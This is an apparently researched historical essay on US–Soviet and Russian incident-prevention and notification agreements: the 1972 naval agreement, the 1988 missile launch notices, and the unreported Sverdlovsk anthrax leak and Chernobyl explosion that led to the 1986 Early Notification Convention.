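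The first review of the agreement began in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American side, told his delegation not to boast or seek secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, tells how the Soviet delegation's luggage missed a connection in New York. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel answered, for reasons he could never explain, that the Americans had not finished searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people what an honest man Weinel was.

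### Whether incidents fell

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement taking effect, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. Winkler also writes that incidents dropped substantially during the first decade, and in 1985 John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the navy, said that the number was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

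The exact numbers are less reliable. According to a review on the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* page, Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the United States and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies combined. At 40 a year, the Soviet Navy alone would have passed that total in under eight years. The rate may have kept falling, but more likely the two counts use different definitions of an incident.

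Both counts also seem to come from the American side. McKinney criticises Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, so it is hard to know whether Soviet officers thought they were usually at fault or whether they kept their own list of American offences.

Even if incidents did fall, the decline could have had other causes. Moss notes that Winkler blamed the earlier incidents partly on the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, during the two years in which the count reportedly dropped by more than half.

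The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 is better evidence, because the fleets were close together and the danger was high. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo found no serious incident between them. The two navies had no agreed rules for such a situation until 1972.

### USS Harlan County and the search for the Korean airliner

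The agreement came under more strain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The following spring the US Navy sent USS Harlan County, a tank landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans said Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement's rules in six incidents with the ship between 11 and 18 April 1980. Navy officials complained to the Soviet naval attaché, and two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

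The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* describes the argument in Washington over whether to go. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the chief of naval operations, considered a postponement. Because of Afghanistan, civilian officials in the Pentagon had already been thinking about delaying the meeting or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. On 29 April Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley recommended that the civilian officials approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

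M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the review. He said the Soviets could claim that a delay breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to negotiate it again. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, so a series of violations was a reason to hold it. The Pentagon refused the postponement, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow to discuss Harlan County.

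Cifrino's first argument could have applied to almost any agreement with a regular meeting, but the second depended on what this meeting was for. The Americans could use the review to get something done about their own complaints, so cancelling it over Afghanistan would have hurt mostly them. Cancelling would have been a natural way to punish the Soviets if the review had been a gesture of friendship.

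The Americans showed their displeasure by cutting the social programme instead, and refused lavish entertainment outside Moscow. The Soviet officers were annoyed, and kept saying that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The social programme stayed modest under Reagan. The visiting Soviets had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in Virginia. The talks themselves were cordial in 1981, 1982 and 1983.

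Lehman said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". When a kind of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's work, but the second example is convincing because he admits in it that the Soviets had a reasonable complaint.

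On 1 September 1983 the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner west of Sakhalin, and Soviet ships then tried to interfere with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The United States complained through the procedure in the agreement. Foley, who then commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviets stopped. According to Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, the Soviets talked openly about their conduct at the 1984 review and did everything they could to restore confidence.

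### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

In 1979 the Carter administration began a more aggressive programme of sending warships through waters over which it thought other countries claimed too much control. Early in 1988 the Reagan administration sent two warships close to the Crimean coast to exercise innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to sail through a country's territorial waters without threatening it. In February two Soviet warships rammed them.

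The 1972 rules did not clearly apply, because they covered only the high seas. The collisions were also deliberate and arose from a legal dispute. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) distinguishes technical risks, such as ships manoeuvring fast and close together, from the political use of an incident to challenge another country's view of the law. Better seamanship can reduce the technical risks but does little to prevent the political use of incidents.

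The annual review still helped. That summer a Soviet admiral complained that the American voyages were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and later recommended that the United States back off. At a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States in effect stopped demonstrating that right off the Soviet coast.

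As a naval officer, Mustin could tell his own government that the other side's complaint was fair, though he could not settle what the law was.

In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a forum similar to that of the 1972 agreement for confrontations on land and in territorial waters. A joint working group used the 1972 agreement as its model, and in June 1989 the two countries signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covers, among other things, troops or aircraft that stray across a border. Other Western countries made naval agreements with Moscow. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such an agreement, including the United States.

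### From Crimea to 2026

Relations between the navies became much worse after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. That April, Fahey writes, a Russian Su-24 made twelve high-speed passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Black Sea. Two years later, in the Baltic, two Su-24s made eleven simulated attack runs against the same ship, and one of them came within thirty feet, although the agreement has banned simulated attacks since 1972.

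In 2016, Winkler called the latest incidents rare hiccups in a 44-year-old accord. Fahey disagreed a year later and thought the agreement's long-term future was in doubt. American and Russian ships and aircraft had interacted more than thirty times in the Baltic in June 2017 alone, though some of these interactions were merely annoying. Events after Winkler wrote support Fahey's view.

The two navies held a review in 2015, their first since the Ukraine crisis began, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes*. They met again in Moscow in June 2016, less than two months after the mock attacks on the Donald Cook, according to EU Reporter's *#INCSEA*. But these meetings worked much less well than the complaints of 1983, and in February 2017 Russian jets made low passes over another American destroyer, USS Porter.

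Further reviews took place each summer from 2017 to 2019. The pandemic prevented one in 2020, and the navies met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). There seems to be no public record of a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. An unannounced meeting is possible but unlikely, because high-level contact between the two armed forces had been suspended since autumn 2021.

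In February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore military contact (gCaptain, 2026). The new line connects General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American forces in Europe, with General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff. It is meant to keep misunderstandings from escalating, and does not replace the annual reviews under the 1972 agreement, in which admirals went through a year of film and charts.

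### Why the agreement lasted

Détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s, helps explain why the two sides signed the agreement, and may explain some of the early fall in incidents. But it cannot explain why the Mediterranean was quiet in October 1973, when the two governments were backing opposite sides in a war, or why the reviews of the early 1980s were cordial. However, Fahey observes that Russian behaviour worsened as political relations did, and the years after 2014 support this. The agreement could survive bad relations, but it could not do much if one government wanted its pilots to intimidate the other side.

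Neither navy wanted to lose ships or men in an accident, but this was as true in 1967 and 2016 as it was in 1975. This shared interest therefore cannot explain why the number of incidents rose and fell.

The agreement's rules mattered because they defined what counted as a breach. But they were not enough on their own, since the pilots who flew at the USS Donald Cook broke one of the clearest rules.

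That leaves the way the navies handled complaints. Winkler's doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the channels between the two navies changed their behaviour more than conventional diplomacy did. His evidence comes largely from American officers, some of whom had led the delegations and would naturally think well of these channels. But the Soviet Navy had its own reason to protect the arrangement. The Soviet Union was traditionally a land power, and Pedrozo points out that the agreement gave its navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Red Army lacked. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought this was why the Soviets were so conciliatory in 1984.

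It also helped that the injured party started the process. The 1971 agreement required a government to report its own mishaps, but under the 1972 agreement a captain reported what the other side had done to his ship. Captains were glad to make these complaints and usually had film of the incident.

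## The 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches

Unlike the naval agreement, the 1988 agreement on missile launches requires the government whose own weapon is involved to give notice, but of a planned launch rather than an accident. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed it in Moscow on 31 May 1988, during a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and it took effect the same day.

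### Taking launch notices out of the arms talks

Earlier agreements already required notice of some missile launches. The 1971 agreement covered only those that would leave the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party, and the 1972 naval agreement covered those that endangered ships or aircraft at sea. The naval agreement requires a public warning, but this only closes an area of sea or sky and need not mention a missile.

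The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have gone further by requiring notice when a government planned to launch several intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), or a single one that would leave its territory, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* on launch notices. It had no such rule for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and it never came into force because Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

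In November 1982 Reagan proposed that both sides announce every test of an ICBM, an SLBM or a land-based intermediate-range missile, whichever way it flew. The Soviets refused to consider such measures apart from a complete arms treaty, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notices published by the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. They had taken the same position on better communications in 1962. The arms talks stopped in December 1983.

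After the talks resumed in 1985, the two delegations wrote similar procedures for launch notices into their joint draft of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). In May 1988, with the treaty still unfinished, the Americans suggested making the notices a separate agreement. The Soviets accepted, and the ministers signed before the end of the month.

The launch notices probably survived because the two governments agreed to them separately from START I. They did not sign that treaty until 1991, and it lapsed in December 2009. Its successor, New START, expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement has no expiry date, and a government that wants to leave must give 12 months' written notice.

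### What a notice contains

Article I requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area for "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile", meaning an ICBM or an SLBM. It makes no exception for missiles that stay over the launching country's own territory or fly away from the other party. The requirement does not cover shorter-range missiles or cruise missiles.

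The 1988 agreement requires notice of ordinary tests that the 1971 agreement does not cover. On 28 August 2026, for example, Russia said it had launched a mobile ICBM from the Plesetsk Cosmodrome, in north-west Russia, to the Kura range in Kamchatka (Eruygur, 2026, *Russia says it launched mobile ICBM from Plesetsk Cosmodrome*). Because the missile came down in Russia, the 1971 agreement did not require notice of the flight, but the 1988 agreement did. It would also have required the Soviets to notify Washington of the March 1980 launches from the Kurile Islands, whatever their planned path, if the missiles were long-range.

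The notice below is invented because the two governments keep the format of their messages confidential. It uses the places from the August launch, with approximate coordinates, and gives the details that Articles I to III require.

| Field | Sample entry | Rule in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| From and to | Russian center in Moscow to American center in Washington | Notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
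| Sent | 26 August 2026 | At least 24 hours ahead |
| Planned launch date | 28 August 2026 | The date, with no hour |
| Launch area | Plesetsk Cosmodrome, Arkhangelsk region | For a launch from land, the area |
| Impact area | Circle of 30 km radius around 57°20′ N, 161°50′ E (Kura range, Kamchatka) | Boundary points, or a centre and radius; the sender chooses the size |
| Valid until | 31 August 2026 | Four days, counting from the planned date |

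An American officer reading such a notice would know where to expect a launch and roughly when, but not the type of missile, the number of warheads or the purpose of the test. START I later required the sender to name the type of missile and the radio frequencies on which the missile would broadcast flight data.

For a submarine launch, the sender reveals even less about the launch point. It only has to name a sea or bay, or one quadrant of an ocean (about a quarter of the ocean's area), so the submarine can stay hidden until it fires.

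The four days allow for bad weather and faulty equipment. If the crew postpones the launch within that time or cancels it, nobody has to send another message, so the other side may never learn that a missile failed on the ground. The agreement also has no rule for a missile that goes off course after a properly announced launch. That would be an accident, and any duty to report it would come from the 1971 agreement and its codes.

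As in 1971, the two sides hold consultations only "as mutually agreed", and the text provides no inspections or penalties.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The centers that carry the notices opened on 1 April 1988, two months before Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the launch agreement. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* of 1987, which created the centers, describes direct satellite links for sending text and graphics. Each side originally sent messages in its own language by encrypted fax. The encryption used random data on floppy disks, which each government supplied through its embassy.

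At first the centers sent only the launch notices required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements. The governments soon added the 1988 notices, along with inspection messages under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Later they added notices under START I and under treaties limiting nuclear tests. Since 1989 each side has also had to announce one major heavy-bomber exercise a year, at least 14 days ahead. Either government may send other messages as a gesture of goodwill.

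The equipment closely resembled that of the modernised hotline, but the governments kept the two links separate because the hotline is for heads of government. The separation also had a practical advantage, because a hotline message got the Soviet leader's immediate attention and would soon have stopped doing so if the line had also carried routine test schedules.

The State Department rules out a role for the centers in managing crises, but its account gives no reason. In November 1983, Senators Nunn and Warner's working group had proposed "crisis control centres" with a broader role, exchanging notices in normal times and giving the governments a reliable channel in a crisis.

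The governments probably dropped the second function because leaders already had the hotline. If officials at the centers had discussed a crisis while the leaders were writing to each other, the two channels could have carried conflicting messages, leaving the other side to guess which one to believe. Officials who only send agreed notices also don't need to ask a president what to say.

Representatives of the two centers must meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working. All messages are confidential unless both governments agree otherwise.

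### The record of notices since 1988

Because of this confidentiality, there seems to be no public count of the notices exchanged. Alberque and colleagues know of no reported disruption since the agreement took effect, but acknowledge that most information about compliance is secret.

The war in Ukraine strained the practice. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, but Moscow pledged to keep notifying the United States of missile tests under the 1988 agreement. At the end of March Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, had to clarify that the pledge still held, according to the Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*.

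That same week, American officials announced that the two countries had stopped exchanging the regular data on their nuclear forces that New START required. In June the United States also stopped sending some of the treaty's notices, including those on the locations of missiles and launchers, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). It withheld the flight data from its missile tests as well. All of this was retaliation under New START and did not remove the separate duty to announce launches.

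The 1988 agreement is easily confused with New START, but it still required launch notices after New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not yet replied to a Russian offer to keep observing that treaty's main limits informally. On the day it expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to go on exchanging launch notices, but he described them as a practice under the expired treaty, according to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*.

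A month later Ryabkov said that the 1988 agreement was working (RIA Novosti, *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков*, 2026). In August the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia was sending launch notices to the United States on a mutual basis (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). RIA Novosti and RT are state outlets, and a government is unlikely to announce that it is breaking an agreement.

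However, the lack of American complaints is better evidence of compliance here than it was for the 1971 agreement. American satellites can detect a Russian ICBM launch, so Washington would know if Russia had launched one without notice, and since 2022 it has had little reason to protect Moscow's reputation. Alberque and colleagues also infer from the lack of accusations on either side that both are still complying. Notices may still have been late or vague without either government complaining publicly.

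In 2024 Russia notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. Analysts generally class the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, so the 1988 agreement probably did not require the notice. Although the missile was part of a real attack, the notice could at least help Washington see that the attack was not aimed at the United States or its allies.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

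The 1988 agreement binds only two countries, but others also launch rockets. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack with American submarine-launched missiles. Neither the 1971 nor the 1988 agreement required anyone to announce the launch, because Norway was not a party to either and the rocket was not an ICBM or SLBM.

A notice from Norway would have helped only if it had reached the officers watching the radar. A message sent to a foreign ministry could easily stay there while the warning crew, under another ministry, saw an unknown object climbing. The 1988 system reduces this risk because the Russian center belongs to the Ministry of Defence. Some risk remains because the agreement requires the sender to deliver the notice to the other side's center, and the receiving government then has to pass it to its own radar crews.

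Russia itself may have been required to notify Washington that day under Article 3 of the 1971 agreement. It could also have sent ATOM 222, the hotline code for asking about unidentified objects. The Americans could have answered that none of their submarines had fired. The Russians might not have believed them, but they could have compared the answer with what their radars showed next. There seems to be no public record that Moscow asked.

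### Wider schemes that stalled or stayed voluntary

The 1995 alarm strengthened the case for covering more launches. In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share information from their early-warning systems, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum to create a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to staff it around the clock. The center would also have exchanged data on other countries' launches. In a case like the Norwegian one, an American officer there could have told Russian colleagues what American satellites had detected.

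A second memorandum, signed in December 2000, went beyond the 1988 agreement. It called for notice of every space launch and of every ballistic missile that would travel more than 500 kilometres and climb above 500 kilometres. Each side would also send another notice within 48 hours after the launch.

Neither scheme came into operation. President George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, gave missile defence priority over these projects, and the two sides could not agree on funding, liability and tax. Russia refused to carry out the December memorandum while the United States continued to pursue missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks on the joint center resumed under President Barack Obama, but the governments gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

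The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code on ballistic missiles adopted in 2002, has far more members than the 1988 agreement and much looser rules. Its 145 members are supposed to announce their missile and space launches to one another. But the code sets no deadline and does not firmly define which rockets it covers, as nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out. China, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran have not joined.

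Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. The United States had been waiting for the memoranda of 2000 to take effect and began sending notices only in June 2010. No one reported any interruption during these years in the notices the same two governments sent each other under the 1988 agreement.

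In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France suggested talks on a notification mechanism for missile and space launches, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*. In August, after a Chinese missile test over the Pacific, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. They also asked for the rocket's general class and planned direction, according to the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) published by Finland's Foreign Ministry. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the demands legally unfounded and muddled, and said they were not addressed to Russia because it already had an arrangement with the United States.

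Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The joint center fits this pattern, since it needed a building, a budget and foreign staff in Moscow. The December 2000 memorandum fits it less well. Its notices would have been more numerous than those of 1988 but similar in kind, and the main obstacle was the dispute over missile defence. The two governments had disagreed about missile defence in 1988 too, but by then they had decided to sign the agreement on launch notices separately.

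### Why advance notice is easier to keep

The trigger in the 1988 agreement leaves very little room for dispute because a government knows whether it plans to launch an ICBM or SLBM. Under Article 2 of the 1971 agreement, by contrast, officials first have to judge whether there is a risk of war. Before a missile test, officials have days to prepare, and an official at the center can send the notice without urgently consulting superiors.

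Hiding a launch is also nearly impossible. The other side's satellites will probably detect it within minutes, so a government that sends no notice keeps the secret for a day at most. It will then have broken the agreement and worried its rival. Many accidents, by contrast, can be kept secret for years.

Notice also does the sender little harm, though it gives the other side time to send ships and aircraft to observe the test. Alberque and colleagues think this may be one reason China has avoided a similar agreement with the United States. China's 2009 agreement with Russia lets each side skip two notices a year, presumably for tests it would rather keep quiet. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the risk of being observed, when each was already watching the other's tests closely.

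An attacker could announce a test and then launch a real strike. Alberque and colleagues raise this worry about India and Pakistan, whose 2005 agreement allows several launches within one announced period. Independent detection limits the danger. The sample notice above describes one missile flying from Plesetsk to Kamchatka, so the other side could tell that something was wrong if 50 missiles flew over the North Pole instead.

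India and Pakistan also have an agreement, which requires at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles. Each side has complained that the other did not announce some tests. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. No rule on advance notice could have helped, because nobody had planned the launch. India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan, and it acknowledged the accident 48 hours later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still believe that India launched the missile on purpose.

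## Accidents that went unreported: Sverdlovsk 1979 and Chernobyl 1986

Two of the worst Soviet accidents of the period involved no nuclear weapon, warship or missile, so none of the three agreements required Moscow to notify Washington. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and Moscow hid the accident for almost thirteen years. In 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station, and Moscow hid it for less than three days.

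### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease caught from infected animals or by inhaling spores. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of American documents on the case, reports at least 68 deaths. Maintenance staff at an anthrax plant in Compound 19, a military installation, had failed to replace a vent filter, and the wind carried spores over the neighbourhood to the south-east.

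In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The treaty allows research for protective purposes and obliges the parties to consult each other about problems, but it does not require them to report accidents. Notifying Washington would therefore have been voluntary, and would have drawn attention to a plant that the treaty banned.

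A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first report of the Sverdlovsk accident in October 1979. The CIA had heard rumours of 40 to 60 deaths but thought the evidence insufficient. After more press reports early in 1980, American analysts re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found previously unrecognised signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

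By March 1980 an American intelligence committee had concluded that the outbreak was probably pulmonary anthrax, the form caught by breathing, and that an accident at the military facility had caused it. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* gives Soviet silence as one reason for suspicion, because the authorities usually announced natural epidemics. The department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but thought it unproven that the plant was still producing them.

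The American ambassador raised the outbreak with the first deputy foreign minister, Georgy Korniyenko, on 17 March 1980, about eleven months after it happened. Viktor Komplektov, head of the Foreign Ministry's American department, replied on 20 March. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), he said that people had caught the intestinal form of anthrax from meat sold without proper veterinary checks. He also said that there had been no quarantine, and that the Americans had no basis for asking because the outbreak had nothing to do with the Convention.

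Komplektov also complained that everything the ambassador told Korniyenko had appeared in the press within a day. The timing made the question look political as well, because a conference reviewing the Convention was meeting in Geneva until 21 March. Four months earlier, Washington had dismissed Brezhnev's complaint about the NORAD false alarm in much the same tone. But a private question would probably have got the same answer, since a true answer would have meant admitting a breach of the Convention.

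Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reports that a State Department spokesman at first called the Soviet explanation "plausible", before senior officials said they were not satisfied. On 28 March the United States asked for confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists from both countries. The Soviet government kept to its explanation and did not let foreign investigators into Sverdlovsk.

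### Why the denial lasted until 1992

Tainted meat was a plausible cover story because anthrax was endemic in the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. KGB agents took medical records from a doctor's office, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk on a fellowship that April noticed nothing unusual.

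Some of the doubt came from Americans. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review its evidence, and he was not convinced. The Reagan administration also accused the Soviets' allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat explanation in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

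The parties to the Convention meanwhile strengthened its rules on consultation. The 1980 conference held that any party could ask for a formal meeting of experts. Later conferences added a right to ask another party for clarification and a duty to respond, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). Moscow also became more forthcoming. The State Department's *Soviets Provide More Info on Sverdlovsk* (1988) records that it had given the Americans a report of two and a half pages by July 1988 and supplied more in August, including the location of the military institute's facility. But the official cause was still bad meat, and Washington had no way to verify this.

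In 1990, under Gorbachev's policy of openness, Soviet magazines and newspapers began to call for an investigation of the outbreak. Ryabkov and Revin (1991), officials in the office of the Soviet state adviser on ecology and health, concluded from military prosecutors' documents that the Ministry of Defence had caused it. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President George H. W. Bush the same in February 1992. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, the first reason he gave was that "nobody asked me about it".

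Meselson's team visited the city that June and again in 1993. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes, and the team's map showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Meselson changed his mind and published the findings in 1994.

He still disagreed with American weapons specialists about how much had escaped. He thought it was between a few milligrams and a gram, which might have come from permitted defensive research, while they thought it must have been pounds. Yeltsin's admission did not persuade everyone in Moscow. In 1998 a general who helped run the Defence Ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons still denied that the laboratory was responsible.

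The years of denial also gave the programme time to recover. Yeltsin said that the head of the KGB had ordered the Sverdlovsk production plant scrapped, but that the military moved the work elsewhere. Wampler and Blanton describe a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could produce an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

### Chernobyl, 26 to 29 April 1986

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at about 1:30 in the morning on Saturday 26 April 1986. Automatic stations in Sweden recorded raised radioactivity on Sunday, but nobody read the measurements until staff returned on Monday.

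At about nine on Monday morning, Moscow time (seven in Sweden), a routine check at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm found radioactivity on the soles of an engineer's shoes. The managers suspected their own reactors. According to an hour-by-hour account published by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, they evacuated the plant and sent about 700 people to a decontamination station. They also prepared to shut down one reactor, gave notice of cuts in electricity sales to Norway and told an oil-fired power station to get ready to replace the lost power. Prompt notice from Moscow would have made all of this unnecessary.

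Readings elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland soon showed that the source lay outside Forsmark. Swedish scientists concluded from the particles that the source was a damaged reactor rather than a weapons test, and meteorologists traced the wind back to the south-western Soviet Union.

A diplomat at the Swedish embassy in Moscow then telephoned the state committee for atomic energy, the ministry of electric power and the committee for nuclear safety, and all three said they had no explanation, according to Schmemann's New York Times report, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. The Swedish meteorologist who had calculated the cloud's path told the Kyiv Post that the denials made him wonder whether he had made a mistake and started a political crisis.

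The officials who took the calls may not have known the truth, but their leaders did. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) shows that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, heard that same Monday about the explosion and a radiation reading near the reactor of 1,000 roentgens, twice a dose that usually kills.

At 7:30 p.m. Moscow time, the Swedish energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, telephoned Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy. She asked him to help find the accident, according to American cables in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986) file. At 9 p.m. a newsreader on Soviet television read a statement of four short sentences, about 67 hours after the explosion and twelve hours after the alarm at Forsmark.

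The Politburo might eventually have announced the accident without Sweden's questions, since too many people had to leave the area for it to stay secret inside the country, but nothing suggests that it would have done so that evening. The IAEA said it did not hear from Moscow until the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Washington learned of the accident from TASS.

On 29 April the Soviet embassy in Stockholm asked Swedish nuclear inspectors how to put out a reactor fire, but could give no details. The Swedes suggested using water and sealing off the core, and referred the Soviets to Britain, which had dealt with such a fire in the 1950s. The Swedish ambassador in Moscow had submitted a long list of technical questions and was still waiting for answers.

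### The 1986 convention on early notification

Dahl said whoever had released the radioactivity was ignoring international agreements on warnings, and the White House called on Moscow to "fulfil its international obligations", according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA. But at the time, no general treaty required governments to tell their neighbours about a reactor accident.

A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states had consented to be bound (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Governments moved this quickly in large part because of the shock of Chernobyl, but the subject was also fairly easy to agree on. After April 1986 no government could expect to hide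 a large release from its neighbours, so promising to report one was a small concession.

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), in the text published by the Centre for International Law, sets three conditions for the duty to notify. The accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel. It must release radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty covers accidents at private companies as well as at government plants.

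The convention does not define "significance", so a reluctant government could argue that a release does not qualify. Swedish officials said on 28 April that the radiation over their country was not dangerous. But the words "may" and "could" favour giving notice early. Neighbouring countries can also measure radiation themselves, so this judgement is easier for them to check than the one in the 1971 agreement, which depends on whether an accident might start a war.

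When the conditions are met, the government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever data it has from the list in Article 5 and keep them up to date. The table compares that list with the first Soviet announcement and with the American embassy's summary of the following evening's television statement.

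| Data required by Article 5 | 28 April | 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | Chernobyl; a reactor "damaged"; no time | Part of the reactor building destroyed |
| Facility involved | The power plant | The fourth unit; the other three shut down |
| Cause and likely development | Nothing | Nothing |
| Type, quantity and height of the release | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weather and water conditions | Nothing | Nothing |
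| Results of monitoring | Nothing | Levels "stabilized"; no figures |
| Protective measures off the site | "Aid is being given" | Evacuation of the plant's settlement and three other areas |
| Expected behaviour of the release over time | Nothing | Nothing |

Sweden most needed the height of the release and the weather data, which would have shown where the cloud was going. Requiring a government to send only the information it has is also sensible, because waiting to be sure of the cause would have taken months. On 28 April the Politburo heard that the plant's staff had followed regulations, which turned out to be wrong.

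Governments must also keep a contact point open at all times and, as far as practicable, answer requests for more information promptly. Because the IAEA can pass the data to any member that asks, a government will find it harder to tell others different things. The Soviet newspaper Izvestia, after reading Politburo papers on Chernobyl, concluded that the leaders had given one version to the East, another to the West and a third to the IAEA, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though a government may opt out when it joins.

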